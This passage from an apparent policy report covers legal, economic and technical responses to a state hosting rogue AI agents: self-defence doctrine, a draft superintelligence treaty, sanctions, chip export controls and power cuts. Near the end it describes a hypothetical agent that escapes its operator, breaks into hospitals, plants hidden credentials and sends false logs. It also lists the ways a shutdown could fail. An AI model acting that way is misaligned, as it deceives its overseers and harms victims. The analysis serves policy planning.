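Self-defence becomes more contentious when the attacker is a private group and the host state did not send it. The unwilling or unable doctrine holds that the victim state may use force on the host's territory, without its consent, if the host will not or cannot stop the threat. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, count at least ten countries that openly endorse it, including the United States, Israel, Turkey, Germany and Australia. Turkey has used it to justify attacks on Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Russia invoked it over Chechen rebels in Georgia but backed away from it when other countries bombed Islamic State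 in Syria.

Supporters say private groups are now so dangerous, and some governments so weak, that a right of self-defense against states alone would be worth little. Opponents reply that the Charter permits force only against an attack by a state or its proxies, and that in all other cases the victim should rely on diplomacy, extradition or the Security Council. They also regard the doctrine as a self-serving invention of a few powerful countries.

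Blum and Goldberg accept a limited right to enter the host state but think it comes from necessity, not self-defence. In private law, someone who damages a stranger's property to escape a danger may be justified and still have to pay for it. They conclude that a victim state owes compensation if the host was unable to stop the threat, though not for harm to the legitimate targets themselves. The victim state owes no such compensation if the host was unwilling. This would give responding states a financial reason to find out whether the host was unable or unwilling before they acted.

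Terranova would go further and drop "unable" from the doctrine, at least where private groups use AI as a weapon. Attacking with AI is likely to be easier than stopping an attack, and the poorest countries will be least able to stop one. If inability alone justified force, they would lose the protection of their borders through no fault of their own. The worry is reasonable, but the change would leave a victim with no right to act against agents operating from a country with no working government, even while those agents were killing people. Compensating the weak host seems a better answer, since it protects the host without requiring the victim to wait.

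An autonomous AI doesn't fit the doctrine neatly. Governments developed it for armed groups, whose members choose to attack. If people are running the agents, the victim state can treat those people as the armed group. If nobody is, the victim state would have to argue that software can commit an armed attack by itself, and there is no precedent for that.

### What the responding states may do to State H

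The responding states could start with retorsion today, because H's denials do not affect whether they can use it. They could block traffic from the site and stop selling chips to H.

Governments that want to use countermeasures would need to show that H runs the agents or knowingly lets others run them. They should send H a formal notice with technical evidence, so that H could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the agents. If the break-ins continued, a country whose hospitals had suffered could reasonably disable the agents through a cyber operation, provided it left the rest of H's systems alone. Governments that reject any duty on states to control cyber activity on their territory would have to show that H was running the agents itself.

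Force would be unlawful on the known facts, because the agents have broken into computer systems but there is no evidence that anyone has died. If patients did die and H's government ran the site, a victim state could claim self-defence directly against H. If the government did not run the site, the victim state would need to rely on the disputed doctrine.

### A treaty written in advance

Most of these difficulties arise because H has promised so little. The most detailed attempt to fix this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, contains the full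 draft.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China form the initial Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Either country can veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work.

Every group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The drafters chose this threshold to slow secret training. At a realistic pace, 16 chips would take two years to reach the banned level, while State H's 2,000 chips would take about six days.

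The limit does much less to stop someone running a finished model. An eight-chip H200 server has half the permitted computing capacity and about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, against a limit of 1,280. An undeclared server could therefore legally hold the 960-gigabyte DeepSeek V4 Pro. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. They also consider lowering the limit to eight H100s, which would cover this server because of its memory. They describe many of their figures as guesses in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

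If a member breaks the rules, Article XI provides for dispute resolution and Article XII for protective actions, which can include disabling the member's chips. Keeping chips in a few known buildings is partly meant to make that easier. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher (2025) included sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure among the possible penalties. The idea resembles MAIM, the proposal that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, but under the treaty members would accept the risk in advance by signing.

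Craig Martin and Michael Kelly also start with the United States and China. In Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), followed by *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, the two governments could reach a bargain out of self-interest, without first trusting each other or sharing the institute's fear of extinction. But the argument applies to rivals who each gain when the other holds back. A small host state that profits from stolen data while foreigners bear the damage has no such reason for restraint, unless the larger powers give it one.

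Dodge and Hochberg of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, think China would sign such a treaty in order to cheat (NIPP, 2026). They write that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The draft treaty partly addresses this by relying on foreign inspectors and each side's intelligence services as well as on Chinese courts. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could make more cooperation possible between the two countries. Responding to cheating after it is detected is a harder problem.

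### Two precedents for built-in enforcement

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The Council then had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. If it did not, they came back automatically, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block them.

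Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The procedure would have expired on 18 October.

The procedure worked as its designers intended, but Iran did not give way. It still keeps inspectors away from the bombed sites. Russia and China declared the return of sanctions invalid, and UN sanctions depend on each country to apply them. When the United States tried to use the same procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, most of the Security Council denied that it still had the right to do so. A treaty on AI could copy the automatic penalty, but it would have to state clearly who can trigger it and leave out the expiry date. It would also need to offer states something in return, since Iran accepted the procedure in 2015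 because it wanted the sanctions lifted.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The Convention's 41-member Executive Council can block the request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper, this is far stronger than the nuclear agency's special inspection, which needs the state's agreement.

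No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013, and the Convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017, but even then other members relied on separate investigations. A government that demands a challenge inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return.

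Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Convention's but reversed the voting rule. Under their draft, an inspection goes ahead only if the whole Executive Council agrees, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or a friendly state. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. With these safeguards, the two powers might sign, but the inspections would be least useful against the members with the most chips.

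The draft gives a member 24 hours to open a suspected site. During that time, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but someone could send a copy of the model out by cable within minutes.

### States that never join

The obvious objection to a treaty is that State H would not sign it. Under international law, a treaty does not bind a country that has not consented to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

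The drafters reply that few countries would stay out, because most governments would follow if the United States and China both wanted the treaty. Security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure would attract them, or sanctions would push them to join. Members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. If one of those countries still tried to build superintelligence, the drafters would treat the attempt as comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Members would promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop it.

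Treaty members can lawfully refuse to sell chips to State H, because they have no duty to supply them. But they can't authorise one another to bomb it, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties and its ban on force protects H whether or not H joins the treaty. Even against a member, a clause authorising force may be hard to use. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. When its Peace and Security Council approved a force for Burundi in 2015, Burundi refused to admit the troops, and the Union's leaders declined to send them without its consent.

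A US-Chinese treaty could still make lawful action against State H easier. The two governments hold two of the five vetoes on the UN Security Council. If they agreed that states outside the treaty must not run certain AI systems, and persuaded Russia, Britain and France not to veto that rule, the Council could make it binding on State H.

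## Economic sanctions on the host state

The responding states will probably try economic sanctions before they consider force, whether or not the Security Council acts. Sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that governments impose to make another government change its policy. The United States and the European Union often impose them without waiting for the Council.

### From a restriction to a change of policy

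If the responding states stopped buying State H's main export, H would earn less foreign currency and import less, and some of its companies would fail. Its leaders would feel the loss themselves or hear about it from people whose support they need. They would weigh that loss against what they would give up by opening the data centre. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) states that sanctions succeed only if the target would lose more by defying the demand than by complying with it.

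H may not lose much from the restriction. It could sell the same goods to someone else at a discount, and smugglers could bring in what it can't buy openly. Financial sanctions are harder to evade, according to Hufbauer and colleagues, because a smuggler can demand cash on delivery, while a lender has to wait for repayment and so avoids risky countries. A powerful country can also make up the target's losses, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Disputes in which the target had such support lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the others.

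Even severe economic losses may not reach the state's leaders. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, argues that unpopular rulers can often protect their supporters and shift the burden onto opponents and people with no political voice. The embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq roughly half its national income, but Saddam Hussein kept his forces in Kuwait until an army drove them out. Pape adds that nationalism makes many people willing to suffer a great deal before giving in to foreigners.

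Leaders hurt by sanctions may still think complying would be worse, especially if the demand threatens their security or their hold on power. To comply, they also have to believe that doing so will end the sanctions. In the 1990s, American officials suggested that sanctions on Iraq would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, which gave him little reason to cooperate with inspectors.

### Secondary sanctions

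Ordinary sanctions mainly bind the citizens and companies of the country that imposes them. If the United States forbids its banks to deal with H, a bank in Dubai can take over the business. Secondary sanctions are meant to prevent this by penalising the bank in Dubai, usually by cutting it off from the American financial system. Since banks settle most dollar payments through accounts at American banks, few international banks could do without that access.

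Hufbauer and colleagues doubted that penalizing foreign companies for doing business with a sanctioned state worked. In 1996 the US Congress approved penalties for foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but the government waived them for European firms, and Iran kept its access to Western money and technology.

Secondary sanctions have had more success since their book appeared. In 2012 the United States began to threaten foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil. These threats and a European embargo cut Iran's oil exports by about half. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, the European Union forbade European companies to comply with them. Large companies such as the French oil firm Total left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States than in Iran.

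The threat is much weaker against a bank that does no business with the United States, and a host state needs only a few such banks. The United States cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from its financial system in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks, but the bank kept handling payments for Iranian oil for years.

### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 disputes that began between 1914 and 2000, which they split into 204 observations because some had several targets or phases. They gave each one a mark from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted it as a success if

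$$\text{result}\times\text{contribution}\geq 9.$$

A score of 9 means that the sanctioning country achieved part of its goal and that sanctions helped substantially. Sanctions succeeded by this standard in 34 percent of cases. The rate was 51 percent for modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 percent for attempts to weaken the target's military or force another major change of policy.

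Pape reviewed an earlier edition, which had found 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 percent. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the others. He found no evidence that the target had given in to demands in another eight. Six more fell outside his definition of economic sanctions, which excludes trade disputes and wartime efforts to weaken an enemy's economy. He judged the last three impossible to classify.

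Much of this gap arises because Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve a political goal by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they helped. Their book, for example, gives Idi Amin's fall in Uganda in 1979 the top score for result because Britain and the United States wanted him gone, although a Tanzanian invasion removed him. Governments that intend to use sanctions instead of force should pay more attention to Pape's figure.

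Both counts give little weight to sanctions that a government threatened but never had to impose. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which involved only threats. The success rate is 27 percent if success means that the target gave in at least partly and cases with unknown outcomes count as failures. It rises to 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and the unknown cases are left out. On this broader definition, 45 percent of the successes came before anyone imposed sanctions.

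Threats of sanctions succeed partly because governments that fear the loss and can accept the demand are likely to yield before sanctions are imposed. Sanctions are then imposed mostly on governments that have decided to endure them. Judging sanctions only by the cases where they were imposed therefore makes them look less effective than they are.

The figures from Morgan and colleagues have their own bias, because nearly half their cases are trade disputes, where the stakes are usually lower than in a dispute over weapons. Of the 845 cases in which governments imposed sanctions, 314 (37 percent) succeeded on the broader definition, close to the 34 percent in Hufbauer and colleagues. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) gives about 40 percent for conventional sanctions and about 20 percent for most narrowly targeted ones, such as bans on luxury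 goods. About a third is a reasonable starting estimate for sanctions in general, but it includes many successes that were due in large part to something else.

### Banco Delta Asia

North Korea has faced some of the heaviest sanctions of any country, and one of the measures that hurt it most involved only about $25 million. In September 2005, the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. It accused the bank of helping North Korea circulate counterfeit dollars and proposed to cut the bank off from American banks. Within days, customers withdrew about a third of the deposits. Macau's government took control of the bank and froze the North Korean accounts.

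The Treasury had named only one bank, but others feared they would be next. By the Treasury's count, about two dozen financial institutions reduced or ended their business with North Korea. Because they acted to protect themselves, the United States did not have to police each one.

North Korea boycotted the talks on its nuclear programme over the frozen money and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The United States agreed in 2007 to release the money, but commercial banks were still so wary of handling it that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to send it through Russia's central bank. North Korea received it in June and shut down its reactor at Yongbyon in July. So the sanctions did help get the reactor shut down, but only after the United States agreed to lift them, and by then North Korea had tested a weapon.

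### What sanctions cost North Korea

After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the Security Council banned sales of heavy weapons, missile parts and luxury goods to the country. It passed nine more resolutions by the end of 2017, and from 2016 these targeted the wider economy as well as the weapons programme. The Council banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, and told every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

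North Korea publishes few economic figures, but South Korean agencies estimate that its exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. They estimate that the economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex if the United States agreed to lift most of the sanctions imposed in 2016 and 2017. The United States refused because North Korea would have kept its weapons and its other nuclear sites.

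Kim's offer is good evidence that the sanctions hurt and that he would trade away only part of the programme. The economy has since started to grow again, helped by arms sales to Russia. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the arsenal has expanded since the first sanctions, and the Council cannot agree on a response. In October 2026, 11 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement backing continued enforcement of the UN sanctions. North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its status as a nuclear power, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The sanctions may have slowed the programme by making parts harder to buy, but nobody can say by how much.

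### How North Korea gets around them

Ships carry much of the forbidden trade. North Korean tankers take on oil from foreign tankers at sea, away from customs officers and often with their tracking transmitters off. The United States told the UN in 2018 that North Korean tankers had delivered illicit oil 89 times in five months and had already broken the annual limit. North Korea also exports coal by ship, and AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a human rights group's finding that these exports have recovered through a shipping network in China and Russia.

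A panel of UN experts, including some from China and Russia, used to investigate such violations and publish its findings. In March 2024, Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal. The panel closed at the end of April, though the sanctions stayed in force.

The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). It has published reports on North Korea's arms trade with Russia, its hacking, and its workers abroad. But all its members are on one side of the dispute, and Security Council Report notes that some Council members seem to consider it less authoritative than a UN body.

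MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that North Korea had between 35,600 and about 101,000 workers in at least 17 countries, most of them in China and Russia. They earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, six years after the deadline for them all to return home. The government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. Russia disguises some as students, and some build military drones there.

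Theft brings in even more. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). In late October 2026 they took $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total for 2026 at $7.4 billion, more than twice what North Korea earned from all its exports in 2016. North Korea will not be able to spend all of this, because exchanges freeze some stolen funds and launderers take a share. It doesn't always need a bank to spend the rest. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* describes how it uses cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons.

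### What sanctions could do to State H

Sanctions would be far too slow to stop an attack by State H's agents. The sanctions that Hufbauer and colleagues scored as successes took 4.4 years on average. The cases that Morgan and colleagues studied were shorter, but only about half ended within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took five days to go from first reaching the internet to running code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines. Sanctions could at best affect whether H was still running its agents months or years later.

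Sanctions also could not make the data centre unaffordable. At 2025 prices, H's 2,000 chips would cost about $60 million. North Korea's workers abroad earned at least seven times as much in one year, despite a worldwide ban on employing them. Export controls might stop H from buying more chips, but financial pressure would work only if H's leaders chose to give up the site.

H's choice would depend a lot on why it shelters the system. If H merely tolerates the operators, closing the site is a modest demand, and sanctions with modest demands succeeded about half the time. If the site is H's own project, the success rate of about 30 percent for major demands is a better guide. The rate would probably be lower still if H were already hostile to the responding states. Sanctions between adversaries succeeded only 19 percent of the time, and most of those successes also involved military force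 or the threat of it.

The responding states should therefore make the threat early, before H comes to depend on the system. They could give H a date by which to let inspectors count and seal the 250 servers, and name the banks they would cut off if it refused. Foreign banks that served the site's operators would face secondary sanctions. If the deadline passed, Hufbauer and colleagues would advise imposing all the sanctions at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find new suppliers and allies. The offer to lift the sanctions should be as specific as the threat, and a freeze alone should be enough for H to have them lifted.

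Most economic sanctions on the host state would be lawful retorsion unless a trade treaty forbade them. Seizing or freezing its government's property might be lawful only as a countermeasure to a breach of international law by the host state.

### When the system earns money for its host

A system that steals could bring its host more money than sanctions take away. According to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026), the Binance theft was worth 22 percent of North Korea's annual economic output. The successful sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' study cost their targets an average of 3.3 percent of national income a year. Before laundering costs and frozen funds, that one theft brought in as much as sanctions of that size would cost North Korea in almost seven years.

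People directed that theft, but they may have had help. Researchers see signs that the hackers use AI, including to choose their victims, as EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports. If H's agents could do the same, H's government would have reason to give in only if

$$L>V+R,$$

where $L$ is what sanctions cost it each year, $R$ is what the agents bring in, and $V$ is whatever else it values about the project, such as intelligence or prestige. Responding states usually concentrate on raising $L$. But a government that has lost its export income needs stolen money more, so sanctions could turn a host that only tolerated the agents into one that depends on them.

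Reducing $R$ avoids this problem. Stolen cryptocurrency is of limited use until someone exchanges it for ordinary money or accepts it as payment, so the responding states could threaten secondary sanctions against exchanges and brokers that do either. After the Binance theft, the tracing firm Chainalysis saw the money pass through thousands of transactions in a short time and suspected that software was moving it. Emailing an exchange and waiting for a reply would be too slow to stop such transfers, so exchanges would need to share lists of stolen funds and freeze them automatically.

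Even sanctions that cut H's banks off from all foreign business would mostly hurt H's government and the people who work for it. An agent with its own cryptocurrency could keep running by renting servers in another country from anyone willing to take that currency as payment.

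## Cutting off chips, cloud services, power and network links

A host state with no money could still run a data centre if it already had the chips and enough electricity. Responding states can therefore also try to cut off the chips, rented computing, power and network connections that the AI needs to run. Some of these come from companies that the responding states can command, and others from the host itself.

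### Who can buy advanced chips

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts the number of highly advanced chip factories in the dozens. American export controls also apply to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the United States can forbid most sales anywhere in the world, though not sales of China's own chips.

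The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence for chip sales to any company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips are going elsewhere. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Some sellers get licences. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain sales to China on several conditions, one of which limits shipments of a chip to half of what American users receive.

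The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on. It exempts American companies operating in those five countries if the sellers report the shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries, so if State H can still buy chips legally, the United States could end those sales without a new law.

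Congress may go further. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that one bill would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding this bill and related ones to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

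### Smuggling

The best public estimate of chip smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of all the compute in China and 330 times what State H has. The true number smuggled could plausibly be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's researchers added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled chips, most likely about a quarter. They made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales, then combined the two for the final figure, giving more weight to the first. The two estimates overlapped a good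 deal, but both rely on guesses about what reporters missed.

The largest alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder and two colleagues of sending Nvidia chips to China through intermediaries in Taiwan and south-east Asia. The alleged methods included forged documents and dummy equipment to fool auditors, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

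State H would need far fewer chips than that. CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the server listings that included a stock figure averaged around 1,200 chips each. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, but one dealer told the New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips, as many as State H has in total.

Enforcement makes smuggling more expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that the Bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling chip technology to China, though more than half came from one case about manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, State H's $60 million of chips would cost $90 million to $120 million, which a government could still afford.

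### Chips that report their location

Once a chip has left the seller, export officials have little idea where it goes. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that may be added to the defence bill, would require a way to check whether exported chips are still where they should be. A House committee approved the act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose the method, which could be audits at the buyer's site, statements from companies or location signals.

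With location signals, a server in a known place times the chip's answer, which the chip signs with a secret key. Because nothing travels faster than light, the time $t$ between question and answer limits how far away the chip can be:

$$d\leq\frac{c\,t}{2}.$$

If a chip's answer reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. So a chip bought for Singapore and moved to a distant State H would fail a check from a server in Singapore, unless the owner had extracted the chip's key and put it in a machine near the server. Signals in real networks take detours, so the check shows roughly which region a chip is in, but not which building.

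People in the industry disagree about whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could track its chips. Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, but a chip seller has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could track its products. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated location tracking in hardware as far from ready but saw no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors.

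The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that attackers could exploit the tracking feature to break into the systems that use the chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when it should call for surprise ones, since a data centre with advance notice could hide missing chips. The dummy equipment in the Super Micro case suggests this is a real weakness. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

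Location checks could show that a chip had disappeared from Singapore, and perhaps help investigators find the smuggler, but they would not stop the chip from working in State H. To do that, the chip's designers would have to add a way to disable it remotely, which would make foreign buyers even more suspicious of American chips.

### How slowly an existing stock shrinks

Suppose export controls worked perfectly and State H never received another chip. Its stock would shrink only as chips failed. If the same fraction fails every year, the number left after $t$ years is

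$$N(t)=N_0\,e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $N_0$ is the number at the start and $\lambda$ is the yearly failure rate. With a rate of 0.09, H's 2,000 chips would fall to

$$2{,}000\times e^{-0.09\times3}\approx1{,}530$$

after three years, enough for 191 servers.

The rate of 0.09 is close to the best published figure. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted training roughly 200 times, equivalent to 8 or 9 percent of the chips per year. This probably overstates permanent losses, because technicians can return some chips to service after a reset or repair. If only a third of the faults were permanent, H would have about 1,830 chips after three years. But chips may fail faster as they age, especially if H cannot get spare parts.

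Even at the higher rate, H could replace a year's losses with 180 smuggled chips. One Chinese dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. Better software alone could also make up for the losses. If H's engineers found ways to run 10 percent more agents on each chip every year, the site could run more agents in three years than it does now.

Denying chips to H does very little to a system that is already running, but it is still worthwhile because it limits growth. With 20,000 chips, H could train a model of Grok 4's size in a year or two instead of a decade or more.

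### Renting computing from abroad

H's operators could also run agents on chips rented in another country, using only an account and a way to pay. For years, US export controls did not cover such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia.

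The November 2026 rule partly closes this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement covers data centres that start serving such customers later, and that operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked sites. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter limits on their own chip purchases, measures much like secondary sanctions.

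The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is equal to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979\times8}\approx758\ \text{chips}.$$

Below this, a data centre could rent out 94 eight-chip servers. That is too few to train a leading model quickly, but enough to support more than a third of State H's operation. A customer could also rent from several data centres with no links to one another.

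All these limits depend on the data centre knowing who its customer is. The Bureau expects operators to investigate their customers and who owns them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a worldwide register of chips and checks on everyone who buys computing. But H's operators could rent through a company in a third country, or their agents could use a password stolen from a legitimate customer.

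Once a cloud company identifies an account the agents are using, it can close it within minutes. Responding states could help by telling cloud companies which addresses, payment accounts and stolen credentials the agents use. This would make it harder for copies to start up outside H, but it would not stop those in H's own data centre, which can run without a cloud company's permission.

### Thailand and the scam compounds

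A foreign government can turn off a site's electricity only if it supplies the electricity. Thailand could do this in 2025 because it sold power to towns across the border in Myanmar, where criminal gangs ran scam compounds, walled complexes whose workers defrauded people abroad over the internet. Many of the workers were victims of human trafficking. Around the town of Myawaddy, a local militia controlled the land and protected the gangs. Myanmar's military government, which was fighting a civil war and relied on the militia as an ally, had done little to stop the gangs.

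On 5 February 2025 Thailand stopped supplying electricity, internet service and fuel to five border locations. The electricity came to about 20 megawatts, nearly seven times what State H's site uses. The larger compounds switched to diesel generators. Ordinary residents had fewer alternatives, and many faced blackouts and higher fuel prices. The gangs got back online through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which had no licence to operate in Myanmar.

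Within weeks, the militia released about 7,000 workers. China was also pressing it to act, and Thai investigators wanted to arrest its leader, so it is hard to say how much the power cut contributed. The compounds soon recovered, and by October journalists had photographed new buildings there and rows of satellite dishes on the roofs.

SpaceX announced that month that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam compounds. At about the same time, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand. Nearby compounds quickly began recruiting the workers who had left.

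Starlink was easier to cut off than diesel because one company could locate the terminals and switch them off. But the compounds had months to rebuild before SpaceX announced that it had acted. An AI operation would be harder to disrupt than the gangs were, because it could move to another building with only a file and wouldn't need to house and guard thousands of workers there.

### Why the United States could not quickly cut the power at home

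Even a government acting on its own territory might struggle to cut off an AI's electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Brown University white paper, October 2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude that if an AI in the United States escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could legally cut its power fast enough.

One example is an agent that a medium-sized company runs on leased servers. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates extra credentials for itself. It also sends the company false logs, so the company notices nothing. Checks on the cloud customer would not help, because the customer is a real business that pays its bills.

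Colgan and colleagues list six steps and would cut power only if the first five fail. The final column shows how each step applies to State H.

| Step | Who would take it in the US | Why it might fail | What changes in State H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or company running the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely | Victims see the attacks but not the site's records |
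| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The AI has credentials nobody knows about | Victims can revoke only their own credentials |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's hardware | The original developer may have no control over the weights |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has lost control of its systems | The operator answers to H's government |
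| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials miss a connection, or lack clear legal powers | Foreign carriers can cut only the links they control |
| 6. Cut grid power | Electricity company or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad | H controls the grid, unless it imports power |

To cut the power, officials would have to know which building to disconnect. The sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. Even if officials disconnected the right building, backup power could keep it running. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent incidents in which data centres stayed on after losing their grid connection.

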